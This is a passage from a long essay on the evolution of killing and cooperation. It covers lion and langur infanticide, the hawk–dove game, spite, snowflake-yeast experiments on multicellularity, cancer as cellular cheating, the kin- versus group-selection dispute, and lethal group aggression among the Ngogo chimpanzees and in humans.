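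Lionesses have several defenses against infanticide. After losing her cubs, a lioness starts mating again within days or weeks but takes months to conceive. Craig Packer and Anne Pusey, in *Adaptations of female lions to infanticide by incoming males (Panthera leo)* (1983), offered a model in which this infertile period can benefit the lioness if it attracts a larger coalition of males, which would presumably hold the pride for longer. Mothers also keep their cubs together and defend them jointly. Infanticide still causes about 27 percent of cub deaths, according to figures collected in *Infant Mortality Risk and Paternity Certainty Are Associated with Postnatal Maternal Behavior*. In some other mammals, pregnant females miscarry when new males arrive. *Contrasting effects of male immigration and rainfall on rank-related patterns of miscarriage* explains that this can be adaptive if the newcomers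 would have killed the infant anyway, because the mother loses less time and food by miscarrying.

Relatives may also help protect an infant. At Mount Abu, Hrdy saw a male she called Mug run along a school roof with an infant in his jaws while two old females, Sol and Pawless, charged at him to get it back. Under Hamilton's rule, old females might take such risks for an infant who is kin because they will have few more offspring of their own, which makes c small.

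Females also commit infanticide, and some animals adopt a rival's young instead of killing them. A later comparison by Lukas and Huchard, summarised in *A Direct Observation of Infanticide by a Female Free‐Ranging Dog*, found infanticide by females in 89 of 289 mammal species, most likely to protect their own young from competition for resources. *Eviction-driven infanticide and sexually selected adoption and infanticide in a neotropical parrot* (Beissinger and Berg, 2024) found that stepparents in a Venezuelan parrotlet adopted chicks as often as they killed them. Males that adopted a widow's brood went on to nest with her and started breeding at a younger age than their competitors. Selection can therefore favour males that feed a rival's chicks, much as it favours males that kill a rival's cubs, because both can breed sooner as a result.

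### Why animals seldom kill adult rivals

In *Origins of violence*, Majolo, Wakes and Ruta (2026) found infanticide in 65 percent of 100 kinds of group-living primate, including humans. They found killings of adults between groups in 22 percent and within groups in 19 percent, although killing an adult might seem to benefit the killer more, since it permanently removes a competitor. Part of the gap may exist because researchers have studied infanticide more systematically. Majolo and colleagues also point to the danger of attacking an adult.

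The benefit is a problem too, because the killer has to share it. Suppose N equally strong males compete for K breeding places, so that each can expect K/N of a place. If one male kills another and survives, N − 1 males remain, and each can now expect K/(N − 1). If the killer's own risk of death is p, the attack pays only when

(1 − p) × K/(N − 1) > K/N

which simplifies to p < 1/N. With 10 rivals, the killer gains only if its risk is below 10 percent. With 1,000 rivals, the risk must be below 0.1 percent. Take 10 males and 5 places. A successful killing raises the killer's share from 0.50 to 0.56 of a place, but it does exactly the same for the eight males who stayed out of the fight.

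Killing is more likely to benefit attackers if they take over something that belonged to the victim, such as a territory, or if several of them can kill a lone victim at little risk to themselves, as chimpanzees sometimes do.

An infanticidal male gets most of the benefit himself, because a male who controls the troop will probably father the mother's next infant. The infant can't fight back, though its mother may. Killing it also hurts a rival, but in a large population that harm brings the killer almost no benefit, for the same reason that killing an adult brings almost none. This is another reason to expect little infanticide where the infant's death would not make the mother fertile sooner.

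### Restraint without the good of the species

Lorenz was right that many fights end without serious injury. In 1973 John Maynard Smith and George Price showed how selection on individuals could produce this restraint. The simplest version of their idea is the hawk–dove game. Two animals of the same species meet over a prize worth V offspring. A "hawk" fights until it wins or is injured, and injury costs C offspring. A "dove" displays, but retreats if the other attacks. The average results are:

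| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk receives | (V − C)/2 | V |
| Dove receives | 0 | V/2 |

Two hawks each have an even chance of winning the prize or being injured, and two doves each have an even chance of getting the prize. Let h be the share of hawks in the population. Hawks do as well as doves when

h(V − C)/2 + (1 − h)V = (1 − h)V/2

and solving this gives h = V/C, provided that C is greater than V. If the prize is worth 2 offspring and injury costs 10, the population settles at 20 percent hawks. With fewer hawks than that, a hawk meets mostly doves and does better than they do. With more, hawks injure each other too often and decline. The same result holds if every animal plays hawk 20 percent of the time.

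At this equilibrium each animal gains 0.8 offspring per contest on average, whereas each would gain 1 if all were doves. But an all-dove population could not last, because a single hawk in it would gain 2. The animals therefore evolve less restraint than would be best for the species.

The formula also accounts for Lorenz's observation about dangerous animals. Better weapons raise C, which lowers the share of hawks. If the value of the prize outweighs the harm from injury, however, every animal should play hawk. An attack on an infant is close to that case, because the infant can do almost nothing to raise C. The game leaves out a good deal, including that real animals can often see which of them is stronger, but it shows that selection can limit fighting without acting for the good of the species.

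### Spite

Each of these killers stood to gain, so none was spiteful in the biologist's sense. Spite is harm that also leaves the actor with fewer offspring. In Hamilton's rule, r × b > c, harm makes b negative, so spite can spread only if r is negative too, meaning the victim shares less DNA with the actor than the average member of the population does.

A randomly chosen rival meets this condition, but only just. Relatedness averages zero over the whole population, including the actor, whose relatedness to itself is 1. The other N − 1 individuals must therefore have an average relatedness to the actor of −1/(N − 1). In a population of 10, a spiteful animal would have to destroy more than nine of a rival's offspring for each of its own that it gave up, and in a population of 1,000, more than 999.

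Spite therefore needs either a very small population or a way to harm only those unlikely to carry the same genes. For example, in some strains of the gut bacterium *E. coli*, a few cells burst and release a poison. Neighbours of the same strain carry a gene that makes them immune, while competing strains die and leave more food. The burst cells have no descendants, but their surviving neighbours carry the same genes. Some biologists prefer to call this altruism, since the cells die and their identical relatives benefit.

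## How single cells became cooperating bodies

The bursting *E. coli* cells die and leave their food to neighbours that carry the same genes. Almost every cell in an animal's body is in a similar position. A human body has tens of trillions of cells, and only the few that become eggs or sperm leave descendants that outlive the body. Yet bodies evolved from free-living cells, which left descendants by dividing. The biologist Richard Michod told Quanta Magazine (2015) that the problem is how such units "relinquish their individual fitness" and become part of a larger unit.

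Single cells have evolved into multicellular bodies many times. Ratcliff (2026), in *Evolutionary Transitions to Multicellularity*, counts at least 45 separate origins among eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus, and further origins among bacteria and archaea. Multicellularity is the strongest case for the view that evolution builds cooperation.

### How a body keeps its cells cooperating

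Most animals and plants grow from a single cell, so their cells are genetically nearly identical. Relatedness between the cells is close to 1, which reduces Hamilton's rule to b > c. A gene that makes a cell give up its own descendants can therefore spread if the rest of the body gains more (b) than the cell loses (c). If ten unrelated cells had founded the body in equal shares, relatedness would be about 0.1, and the rest of the body would have to gain more than ten times what the cell loses.

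Starting each body from one cell also weeds out mutants. A mutant cell that divides when it should not can exploit the cells around it that divide normally. But if the mutation gets into an egg, every cell of the next body carries it, and that body will probably die before it breeds.

Early in life, many animals also set aside a germ line, the cells that will produce eggs and sperm. In National Geographic's *How I became we, which became I again*, the biologist Richard Lenski explains that the other cells die with the individual, whereas germ-line lineages can go on indefinitely. A liver cell that multiplies out of control may leave billions of descendants, but they all die with the animal. An early germ line is not essential, since plants form their reproductive cells late, from growing shoots. Stiff walls hold plant cells in place, so cells that multiply out of control cannot easily spread.

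Other controls act on cells directly. An animal cell normally divides only when other cells signal it to, and stops when neighbouring cells crowd it. Many body cells also lose some DNA from the ends of their chromosomes at each division, and after several dozen divisions they stop dividing permanently.

A cell with badly damaged DNA may undergo programmed cell death, or apoptosis. Its own enzymes cut up its contents, and nearby cells absorb the pieces. Immune cells can trigger the same process in an infected or abnormal cell. Apoptosis also shapes healthy bodies. Human fingers separate because the cells between them die in the embryo.

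### Cancer as selection inside the body

Cancer develops when these controls fail. *Cancer across the tree of life* (Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues, 2015) describes it as cheating on the cooperation that holds a body together. *Principles of cooperation across systems* lists the five foundations of this cooperation that cancer cells violate: limits on division, controlled cell death, division of labour, resource allocation, and upkeep of the environment around cells.

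Lewontin's three principles apply inside a tumour. Mutations make cells differ, daughter cells inherit the differences, and some lineages multiply faster than others. A mutant cell whose lineage doubles every 100 days produces about a billion cells after 30 doublings, which take a little over eight years. A billion cells fill roughly a cubic centimetre. Selection among cells favours such growth even though it may kill the body, much as selection among sperm favours the mouse gene that causes sterility.

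A few cancers outlive their host by spreading to other animals. Living tumour cells pass between dogs during mating and between Tasmanian devils through biting. The dog tumour has survived for thousands of years after the death of the animal in which it began.

Cancer cells may also cooperate with each other. *Principles of cooperation* suggests that selection among clusters of cancer cells could favour cells that release growth factors or attract blood vessels, because their neighbours benefit too. Some cells might even stop dividing and support those that keep dividing. This is still a hypothesis, but if it is right, cooperation among cells can help kill the body they live in.

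### Ratcliff's snowflake yeast

The first bodies left almost no record of how they formed, so Ratcliff, Denison and colleagues (2012) tried to make new ones in *Experimental evolution of multicellularity*. They grew ten populations of single-celled baker's yeast in shaken tubes. Once a day they let each tube stand for 45 minutes, then moved only the bottom hundredth of the liquid to fresh food. After the first week, they used a brief spin in a centrifuge instead of letting the tubes stand. Clumps sink faster than single cells, so a mutant that formed clumps was more likely to be transferred.

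Within 60 days, snowflake-shaped clusters had evolved in all 15 populations across two experiments. The first clusters that the researchers analysed came from between 14 and 28 transfers. When the researchers selected for fast sinking, the clusters were 34 percent fitter than single cells. Without that selection, they seemed to be about 10 percent less fit, though the evidence for this was weaker.

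*Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast* traces the change to the loss of function of a single gene, ACE2, which normally helps a daughter cell separate from its mother. Without it, the cells stay attached and form branches. When a cluster becomes too crowded inside, a branch snaps off and grows into a new cluster. Each branch descends from the one cell at its base, so a new cluster is nearly always a clone. This way of growing separates cheating mutants from the cells they could exploit, so the yeast needed no special defence against them.

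Selection then began to change the clusters themselves. Ratcliff and colleagues divided a population of snowflake yeast into lines and gave some only 5 minutes to sink and others 15 or 25. After 35 more transfers, the 5-minute lines sank 20 percent faster, and their clusters grew to more than twice the ancestral size before they reproduced.

Cell death also increased, though it never exceeded 2 percent of cells. The dying cells seemed to act as break points. Among 17 broken-off branches that contained dead cells, 76 percent had a dead cell at the point of separation, compared with 6 percent expected by chance. When the researchers used a chemical to raise cell death in an early strain from 0.2 to 2.7 percent, the size of the branches that broke off fell from 40 percent of the parent's size to less than 30 percent.

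Large yeast clusters grow slowly, probably because their inner cells run short of food, so small offspring can have an advantage. A gene that kills 20 cells in a clone of 1,000 can still spread if those deaths lead the cluster to leave slightly over 2 percent more descendants. The clusters only partly resemble an animal's body. They were already breaking up when hardly any cells were dying. Any surviving cell can also found a new cluster, so there is no separate germ line.

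The researchers later ran the experiment for much longer. Bozdag, Zamani-Dahaj and colleagues (2023), in *De novo evolution of macroscopic multicellularity*, began with yeast from which they had deleted ACE2, and selected for size over 600 daily rounds, or about 3,000 generations. In the five populations that could not use oxygen, the average cluster changed as follows:

| | At the start | After 600 rounds |
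|---|---|---|
| Radius | 16 micrometres | 434 micrometres |
| Number of cells | about 100 | about 450,000 |
| Length of a cell compared with its width | 1.2 times | 2.7 times |
| Strength and toughness | weaker than gelatin | similar to wood |

The largest clusters were more than a millimetre across, about the size of a fruit fly. At first, longer cells packed together with less strain. Later the clusters' branches tangled, so a cluster held together even when some bonds between cells broke. In competition with the original snowflakes, the evolved yeast rose from 52 to 99.9 percent of the population in three days.

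The ten populations that could use oxygen stayed microscopic. Oxygen was scarce in the tubes and reached mainly the outer cells, so larger clusters were at a disadvantage that yeast unable to use oxygen did not face. *Metabolically driven flows enable exponential growth in macroscopic multicellular yeast* found that large clusters stir the liquid around them as they feed. This brings nutrients to the inner cells, where a shortage of food might otherwise have limited cluster size in a similar way.

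A first step towards bodies can be quick, at least in a laboratory. Ratcliff's 2026 summary reports that yeast, algae, bacteria and single-celled relatives of animals have all formed groups in such experiments within 100 to 750 generations. No yeast experiment has produced anything like an eye or a nerve. Researchers chose sinking because it is easy to select for, but predators can have a similar effect. In an earlier experiment that Ratcliff and colleagues describe, a single-celled alga evolved eight-celled clusters after researchers exposed it to a predator with a small mouth.

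Other experiments complicate the link between clusters and cooperation:

- Clusters may spread without any benefit from being clusters. *Constraints on the G1/S transition pathway may favor selection of multicellularity* reports that in yeast lacking a gene that helps control cell division, snowflakes outcompeted single cells in cultures that the researchers simply grew and diluted.
- Yeast that clumps by sticking to other cells can improve faster at sinking. In *Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles*, its settling rate rose 12-fold in 24 weeks, against 1.3-fold for snowflakes. But these clumps form as the cells sink, so they don't grow and reproduce as snowflakes do.
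- Clonal growth does not keep out cheats from elsewhere. *Population density constrains coexistence of cooperative and cheating Kluyveromyces lactis* describes single cells of another yeast that attach to snowflakes, sink with them and grow faster than they do.

### Five conditions for cooperation

Near-identical cells are an extreme case, and animals also cooperate with distant relatives and strangers. In 2006 the mathematical biologist Martin Nowak described five ways in which selection can favour this. A cooperator pays a cost so that another individual gets a benefit, both measured in offspring, while a defector accepts help and gives none. Without some further mechanism, defectors always do better. Nowak derived a simple condition for each mechanism:

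| Mechanism | How it works | Cooperation can evolve if |
|---|---|---|
| Kin selection | Helpers aid relatives | relatedness is greater than cost divided by benefit (Hamilton's rule) |
| Direct reciprocity | The same two individuals meet repeatedly | the chance of another meeting is greater than cost divided by benefit |
| Indirect reciprocity | Helpers earn a reputation, and others help them | the chance of knowing someone's reputation is greater than cost divided by benefit |
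| Network reciprocity | Individuals deal only with neighbours, so helpers form clusters | benefit divided by cost is greater than the average number of neighbours |
| Group selection | Groups of cooperators grow and split faster | benefit divided by cost is greater than 1 plus the maximum group size divided by the number of groups |

In direct reciprocity, suppose each act of help gives the recipient a benefit of 3 and the helper a loss of 1. Cooperators play "tit for tat", which means they help at the first meeting and afterwards copy whatever their partner did last time. If the chance of another meeting is 0.5, a pair meets twice on average. Two cooperators each gain 3 − 1 = 2 per meeting, or 4 in all. A defector paired with a cooperator gains 3 at the first meeting and nothing later, so defectors can't invade a population of cooperators. If the chance is only 0.2, a pair meets 1.25 times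 on average. Cooperators then gain 2.5 each, less than the defector's 3, so defectors can invade. The two strategies do equally well when the chance of another meeting is one third, which is the helper's loss divided by the recipient's benefit.

Cooperation may not get started even when the condition is met. A cooperator loses 1 to every defector it meets, so in a mixed population where partners meet at random, cooperators do better than defectors only if they are common enough. They must make up more than half the population if the chance of another meeting is 0.5, but only about 6 percent if it is 0.9.

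Cells in a body need neither memory nor reputation to cooperate, because they are almost as closely related as possible. *The paradox of cooperation among selfish cancer cells* examines which of the same five mechanisms could sustain cooperation in tumours.

### The dispute over group selection

Nowak counted kin selection and group selection as separate mechanisms, but many biologists regard them as two descriptions of one process. The argument became bitter in 2010, when Nowak, Corina Tarnita and the entomologist E. O. Wilson attacked inclusive fitness, the theory behind Hamilton's rule, in *Nature*. Woodford (2019) recalls in *Evaluating inclusive fitness* that 137 biologists signed one reply. Wilson's role was particularly surprising because he had once been a leading supporter of the theory.

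Some of the disagreement is about how to count the effects of cooperation. For example, suppose there are two groups, each with ten animals, and each animal would leave 1 offspring without help. A cooperator gives up that offspring, but its help adds 5 offspring to its group, split equally among all ten members, including itself.

| | Cooperators at the start | Offspring per cooperator | Offspring per defector | Cooperators among the offspring |
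|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 8 of 10 | 4 | 5 | 32 of 42 (76%) |
| Group B | 2 of 10 | 1 | 2 | 2 of 18 (11%) |
| Both | 10 of 20 | – | – | 34 of 60 (57%) |

The cooperators' share falls within each group but rises from 50 to 57 percent overall. The same 60 births can be explained in two ways. A supporter of group selection would say that group A outgrew group B by enough to outweigh the losses within the groups. A supporter of kin selection would look at who receives the help. The average cooperator lives in a group that is 68 percent cooperators, and the average defector in one that is 32 percent. The difference, 0.36, is the relatedness in Hamilton's rule. Multiplied by the benefit of 5, it gives 1.8, which exceeds the cost of 1.

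The dispute was also about biology. The main test case was insects such as ants, whose workers give up breeding to help others breed, and researchers disagreed about whether the 2010 model changed anything that biologists believed about them. *Relatedness, Conflict, and the Evolution of Eusociality*, a study by David Queller and two colleagues, concluded that it did not. Nowak and Allen (2015) objected in *Inclusive Fitness Theorizing Invokes Phenomena That Are Not Relevant* that inclusive fitness is of limited value and that attempts to rebut the 2010 paper had relied on "dubious mathematics". Queller, Rong and Liao (2015) answered in *Some Agreement on Kin Selection and Eusociality?* that the 2010 model neither refuted kin selection nor offered new insight. According to them, the model's defenders now said only that if relatedness is high and constant, other factors decide which species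 evolve sterile workers, which already follows from Hamilton's rule.

Queller and colleagues have the stronger argument about the ants, because a new method of calculation matters to biologists only if it changes a prediction or an explanation. The theoretical dispute has continued, and researchers have argued in recent papers that textbooks should replace inclusive fitness with an alternative measure. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, reply that the supposed failures of inclusive fitness rest on misunderstanding and that the alternative cannot by itself predict the direction of selection.

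Whichever method a biologist uses, whether helpers can spread in a particular species depends on how much groups differ, how often individuals move between them and how often whole groups fail. These facts have no bearing on whether it is good to sacrifice oneself for a group.

### Alexander's parable

In 2015 the psychiatrist Scott Alexander turned the history of cooperation into a moral story, *The Goddess of Everything Else*, on his blog Slate Star Codex. The Goddess of Cancer creates life and gives it one command: "KILL CONSUME MULTIPLY CONQUER." Her rival, the Goddess of Everything Else, shows the creatures flowers, music and friendship. They long for these things but cannot disobey their maker, so the rival makes their obedience serve her too. Single cells join into bodies, animals into packs and hives, and people into civilisations. Each time the Goddess of Cancer strikes back, with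 tumours, theft or war. In the end nothing remains of the nature she gave people, and they spread peacefully among the stars.

The parable correctly shows that selection can favor cells that join together, an important part of the biology. Once joined, Alexander's cells multiply "far past the numbers of those who had stayed in the swampland". Selection also favored snowflake yeast, which outnumbered single cells because researchers discarded most of the cells that did not sink.

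Selection produced both bodies and tumours, though the story credits them to different goddesses. The cells in a body cooperate because they are genetically almost identical, and because bodies whose cells did not cooperate left fewer descendants. Death maintains this cooperation, both when a damaged cell destroys itself and when a body full of tumours dies. Better cooperation among cells also made animals better at killing. Alexander lists the tiger's strength among the second goddess's promises, and a tiger's cells cooperate when it kills a deer.

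Many lineages have never become multicellular, and single-celled life still flourishes, although the order of events in the parable also suggests that evolution moves towards wider and kinder cooperation. Alexander calls his goddesses a "poetic personification", so reading the story as a proof would be unfair. Its ending is right that the products of selection can come to want things other than descendants, as people who use contraception already do.

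The values come from Alexander and his readers, who prefer music and friendship to killing and would have just as much reason to if no cell had ever joined another. The history also doesn't show that cooperation is good in itself. If it were, that would count in favour of a tiger's hunt or a well-organised tumour, since both depend on cooperating cells. People who admire cooperation usually care about what it achieves and whom it harms. Apoptosis kills vast numbers of cells every day in a healthy body, and people don't object because a skin cell presumably has nothing to lose that matters to it. A society that treated its members the same way would also be cooperative, but they would lose things that matter to them.

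## Group killing in the Ngogo chimpanzees and in humans

Cooperation also makes some animals better at killing their own kind. Male chimpanzees stay for life in the community they were born into, while females usually leave at adolescence. The males patrol the edges of their territory together and may kill a lone chimpanzee from a neighbouring community. The fullest record of such killing comes from Ngogo, in Uganda's Kibale National Park, where researchers have observed the chimpanzees nearly every day since 1995.

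### What the Ngogo males gained

Between 1998 and 2008 the Ngogo chimpanzees killed 21 members of neighbouring groups, 13 of them in an area north-east of their territory. In 2009 they moved into that area, which enlarged their territory by 6.4 square kilometres, or 22 percent. Wood, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression*, compared the three years before the expansion with three years that began in February 2010. They left an eight-month gap after the expansion because chimpanzee pregnancies last that long.

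| | Three years before | Three years after |
|---|---|---|
| Births | 15 | 37 |
| Chance that an infant died before age three | 41% | 8% |
| Expected offspring surviving to age three, for a female who lives to 50 | 2.2 | 7.4 |

Births can rise simply because a community has more females of breeding age, so the researchers also compared females of similar ages. After the expansion, a female was about 2.3 times as likely to give birth in a given year as a female of similar age before it.

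Three other explanations for the higher birth rate did not fit the data. Infant deaths make mothers fertile sooner, as in langurs, and could have raised the birth rate, but fewer infants died after the expansion. The later period also did not begin with more breeding females without young infants. Fruit might have become more plentiful for reasons unrelated to the expansion, but the proportion of trees in fruit was no higher in the later years and may have fallen slightly.

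This is still a before-and-after study of one community that expanded once. Without a similar community that kept its old borders, nobody can rule out some other change around 2009, such as less disease. The numbers are also small. About six of 15 infants died before the expansion (41 percent), and about three of 37 died after it (8 percent). The estimated risk of death was 5.7 times as high before the expansion, but the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 21.5. The study is good evidence that the community did better, but much weaker evidence of how much better. It also can't separate the effect of extra food from that of having fewer neighbours left to kill Ngogo infants.

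Males did nearly all the killing, and males of the community fathered all its infants, so the killers' genes benefited when more infants survived. Animals that kill adult rivals usually share the benefit with many others, but at Ngogo they shared it only among the roughly 30 adult males of one community. On the figures above, about 9 infants would have reached age three before the expansion and 34 after it. If the new land explains the whole difference, each male gained an average of nearly one extra surviving infant in three years. But a male who avoided the fighting would have had the same chance to father the extra infants.

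### The community divides

The Ngogo community, the largest known among chimpanzees, grew to almost 200 members. They moved between two loose clusters, which researchers called Western and Central. According to Sciency Thoughts' *Lethal conflict during the fission of a Chimpanzee group* (2026), 29 percent of the chimpanzees switched clusters each year, and 44 percent of the infants tested had parents from different clusters.

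On 24 June 2015 a Western party heard Central chimpanzees nearby. Normally the two parties would have mingled, but the Western chimpanzees went quiet and ran away, and the Central chimpanzees chased them. The clusters then avoided each other for six weeks, which nobody had seen before. By 2018 they were separate groups with separate territories.

*Lethal conflict after group fission in wild chimpanzees* (Sandel, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that over the next seven years the Western group made 24 attacks on the Central group and killed at least seven mature males and 17 infants. Some of the males killed had groomed and patrolled with their killers for years. Another 14 adolescent and adult Central males disappeared without showing signs of illness. Scientific American's *Two hundred chimpanzees are embroiled in a ‘civil war’* mentions at least two more attacks since the study's data ended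 in 2024.

Mongabay's *Chimp civil war follows rare community split in a Ugandan national park* (2026) gives the Central group's death rate from these attacks as 3,376 per 100,000 a year, compared with a median of about 100 per 100,000 in other chimpanzee populations. The Central group's rate amounts to three or four deaths a year in a group of about 100 chimpanzees.

The attackers came from the smaller Western group, which had 10 males over the age of 12 in 2018, while the Central group had 30. The Western males have since driven the Central group out of much of the land they once shared, according to Arizona State University's *Rare, violent rift discovered in Ngogo chimpanzee group from 'Chimp Empire'* (2026). Biologists usually expect the larger group to win such conflicts, but a raid's success depends on how many attackers reach one victim, and the Western males were more closely bonded.

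The Western males were probably not killing their own young. The attacks on infants began in 2021, and the last infant known to have parents from both sides was conceived in March 2015. The killings of adults are harder to explain, because males who grow up in the same community may be brothers or cousins. Under Hamilton's rule, killing a relative requires a larger gain than killing a stranger for selection to favor it. The births that Wood and colleagues counted followed the earlier expansion, so we can't use them to judge whether the Western males are gaining enough.

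The researchers suspect several causes for the split. Five adult males and a female died in 2014, and some of those males may have linked the clusters. A new male rose to the top rank in 2015. An epidemic in January 2017 killed 25 chimpanzees, including one of the last Western males still on good terms with the Central side. The earlier conquest may also have contributed. It probably helped the community grow too large for males to maintain good relations, and it weakened the neighbours whose threat had given the males a reason to stay together.

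Michael Wilson, a primatologist who was not involved in the study, told Mongabay that shifting relationships clearly mattered but that something must have made them shift. He also thought "civil war" was the wrong name for "a group fission followed by fighting". Sandel also cautioned against the term in UT Austin's *First Clearly Documented Split in World's Largest Known Chimpanzee Community*. The only earlier report of such a split comes from Jane Goodall's site at Gombe, Tanzania, in the 1970s. Some primatologists doubted that the Gombe split was natural, because people had been giving the chimpanzees bananas.

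### Human disturbance and the bonobo comparison

The objection about the bananas at Gombe is part of a wider one, that chimpanzees kill because people feed them, cut down their forests or bring in disease. A team led by Michael Wilson tested this in *Lethal aggression in Pan is better explained by adaptive strategies* (Wilson, Boesch and colleagues, 2014), using records from 18 chimpanzee communities. The records included 152 killings, of which researchers had seen 58, inferred 41 from strong evidence and suspected 53.

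Communities with more males and denser populations had more killings. A model with those two factors had 6.8 times as much support as one based on feeding, disturbance and the size of the protected area. The highest rate was at Ngogo, where nobody had fed the chimpanzees, and there were no killings at Bossou, in Guinea, the site that people had altered most. When the Ngogo data were left out, only density had a clear effect, and when suspected killings were included, only the number of males did. Human disturbance had no clear effect in any version of the analysis.

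Wilson and colleagues found no link between chimpanzee density and human disturbance, though 18 communities are too few to rule out a modest one. A defender of the disturbance explanation could still argue that logging crowds chimpanzees into the remaining forest, which would make density itself a sign of human impact.

The same study covered four communities of bonobos, which are as closely related to humans as chimpanzees are. The chimpanzee records add up to 426 years of observation, with one known or suspected killing every 2.8 years. At that rate, the 92 years of bonobo records should contain about 33 killings. They contain one, and it is only suspected. (The contrast is statistically clear for eastern chimpanzees, the ones at Ngogo and Gombe, but not for western ones, which kill less often.)

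Bonobos from neighbouring communities often spend long periods together, grooming and sharing food, but they also fight, and some are injured. *A lethal incident during an intergroup encounter in bonobos* (Gareta García, Fornof and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in August 2024 in the Democratic Republic of Congo, in which four females and a male chased and beat a mother from another community. Soon afterwards a juvenile from the attackers' side was carrying the mother's 52-day-old daughter. The juvenile's adolescent brother took the infant, dragged her along the ground and dropped her from a tree. The siblings' mother then carried the infant, and seems to have tried to nurse her, until the infant died the next day.

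The researchers don't call this death infanticide, because they saw nobody attack the infant during the fight, and the female who carried her behaved more like an adoptive mother. It is the first documented death of its kind in bonobos, and it was very different from a chimpanzee raid.

### Lethal violence across mammals

Gómez, Verdú and colleagues compiled causes of death for 1,024 mammal species in *The phylogenetic roots of human lethal violence* (2016). On average, members of the same species caused 0.3 percent of deaths, and almost 40 percent of species had at least one such death on record. Meerkats had the highest rate, at over 19 percent, according to *The evolutionary level of human violence* (Why Evolution Is True, 2016).

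Closely related species tend to have similar levels of killing, so the researchers estimated the human level from our position in the mammal family tree. Their estimate was 2 percent of deaths, close to those for the ancestral ape (1.8 percent) and the earliest primates (2.3 percent). If 3 percent of a population dies each year, 2 percent of deaths is 60 killings per 100,000 people a year.

They then compared the estimate with records from more than 600 human populations. The level of killing in prehistoric bands and tribes was close to the estimate. Most later periods were more violent, until the level fell sharply in modern times. Societies with a state were below the estimate. Levels varied widely within each period, and skeletal records may miss some killings because many fatal wounds leave no mark on bone.

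The 2 percent is a prediction from our relatives, not the share of violence that is in our genes. Some of what we share with those relatives is a way of life, and mammals that live in groups and defend territories kill each other more. The family tree also predicts poorly in some cases. For example, chimpanzees and bonobos are each other's closest relatives but differ greatly in lethal violence.

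Majolo and colleagues also object that Gómez and colleagues added together infanticide, cannibalism and the killing of adults, which have different causes. Majolo's team separated types of aggression in 100 kinds of primate and measured how closely they had evolved together, on a scale where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. Killing adults from other groups scored 0.52 with killing adults from one's own group, 0.44 with infanticide, and −0.01 with mild aggression towards other groups, such as chasing and threatening.

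Primates that often squabble with their neighbours therefore don't seem especially likely to kill them. But the last figure could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.59 and 0.55, so the analysis may have missed a moderate link. The data also record only whether a species has ever been known to kill, not how often. They count against the idea that killing is an extreme form of ordinary aggression, but they don't refute it.

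### Why killing in groups takes cooperation

A chimpanzee that attacks a healthy adult male alone could easily be maimed. Attackers typically outnumbered the other side by eight to one in the raids between communities for which Wilson and colleagues had full counts. With that advantage each attacker risks very little, so even a small share of the captured land may be worth the effort. Human battles are harder to explain this way, because many fighters on both sides may die, and those who stay at home also benefit from a victory.

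Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, simulated how a willingness to fight could evolve anyway. Their model has two inherited traits. Altruists benefit their whole group at a loss to themselves, and parochial individuals are hostile to outsiders. Only those with both traits fight. The simulation starts with 20 groups of 26 individuals, all tolerant and selfish, and runs for 50,000 generations. *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* sets out its steps.

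In each generation every group meets another. If the meeting is friendly, the tolerant members benefit, as they would from trade. If it is hostile, war may follow, and it is likelier when one side has many more fighters. Suppose half of one group are fighters and 30 percent of the other:

1. The difference is 20 percentage points, so a hostile meeting leads to war 20 percent of the time.
2. In a war, each fighter on either side has a 14 percent chance of dying.
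3. The stronger group wins 60 percent of the time, and otherwise the war ends in a draw.
4. If the stronger group wins, half of the losers still alive are killed, and the winners' offspring take the place of the dead.

One extra fighter in a group of 26 raises the group's chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points, while the fighter faces a 14 percent risk of death. Selection within each group therefore works against fighters. They can spread only because groups with many fighters replace groups with few.

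In the model, neither altruism nor hostility survived without the other. The population spent most of its time in one of two states, with a large majority of either fighters or tolerant, selfish individuals. Self-sacrifice was common only in the warlike state, where war killed 3.6 percent of the population per generation. That is less than a third of the figure that Choi and Bowles took from archaeology and studies of small societies.

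The model shows that altruism and war could have evolved together, and its makers say that whether they did is an empirical question. Richard Wrangham, a primatologist at Harvard, doubts that they did. In *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression* (2019), he points out that hunter-gatherer groups rarely die out and take in many newcomers, which reduces the differences between groups. The model does let a quarter of each group move every generation, so migration alone doesn't refute it. Chimpanzees also have deadly conflicts between groups, but they haven't become gentle within their own groups. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* puts their death rate from such conflicts at 69 to 287 per 100,000 a year, similar to that of people in hunter-gatherer and small farming societies. Human societies that fight more wars also tend to have more violence among their own members.

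Wrangham distinguishes two kinds of aggression. Reactive aggression is a hot-tempered response to a threat or provocation, while proactive aggression is a planned attack aimed at some reward. Humans show unusually little reactive aggression but are very capable of planning to kill. By Wrangham's figures, aggressive conflicts within a group are between a hundred and a thousand times rarer among people than among wild chimpanzees or bonobos.

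Wrangham explains this combination by self-domestication. Foxes bred only for tameness develop other features of domestic animals, and human fossils from about 315,000 years ago onward have some of these features, such as shorter faces and smaller teeth. He proposes that language allowed weaker men to agree in advance to kill a violent bully. If they did so over thousands of generations, hot-tempered men would have left fewer descendants, and these planned killings would have made the species calmer.

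Coalitions in modern hunter-gatherer societies sometimes execute a man who tries to dominate them. But nobody knows when language became good enough to plan such killings. Wrangham, quoted in *Human domestication and the roles of human agency in human evolution*, also concedes that past rates of execution are impossible to measure. Chimpanzee coalitions also kill members of their own group, and *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness* treats this as a severe problem for any theory that relies on execution alone. Self-domestication is a reasonable explanation of the fossils and of human calm, but the evidence for its cause is indirect.

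### Born killers or peaceful apes

The biology gives limited support to the conclusion, which some people draw from the chimpanzees, that humans are born killers. Chimpanzees and hunter-gatherers kill outsiders at similar rates, but according to *A case of intercommunity lethal aggression by chimpanzees*, we cannot know whether both inherited the behaviour from a common ancestor or evolved it separately. Bonobos are an equally good model for humans. Human rates of killing have also changed too much with political organisation to reflect a fixed drive.

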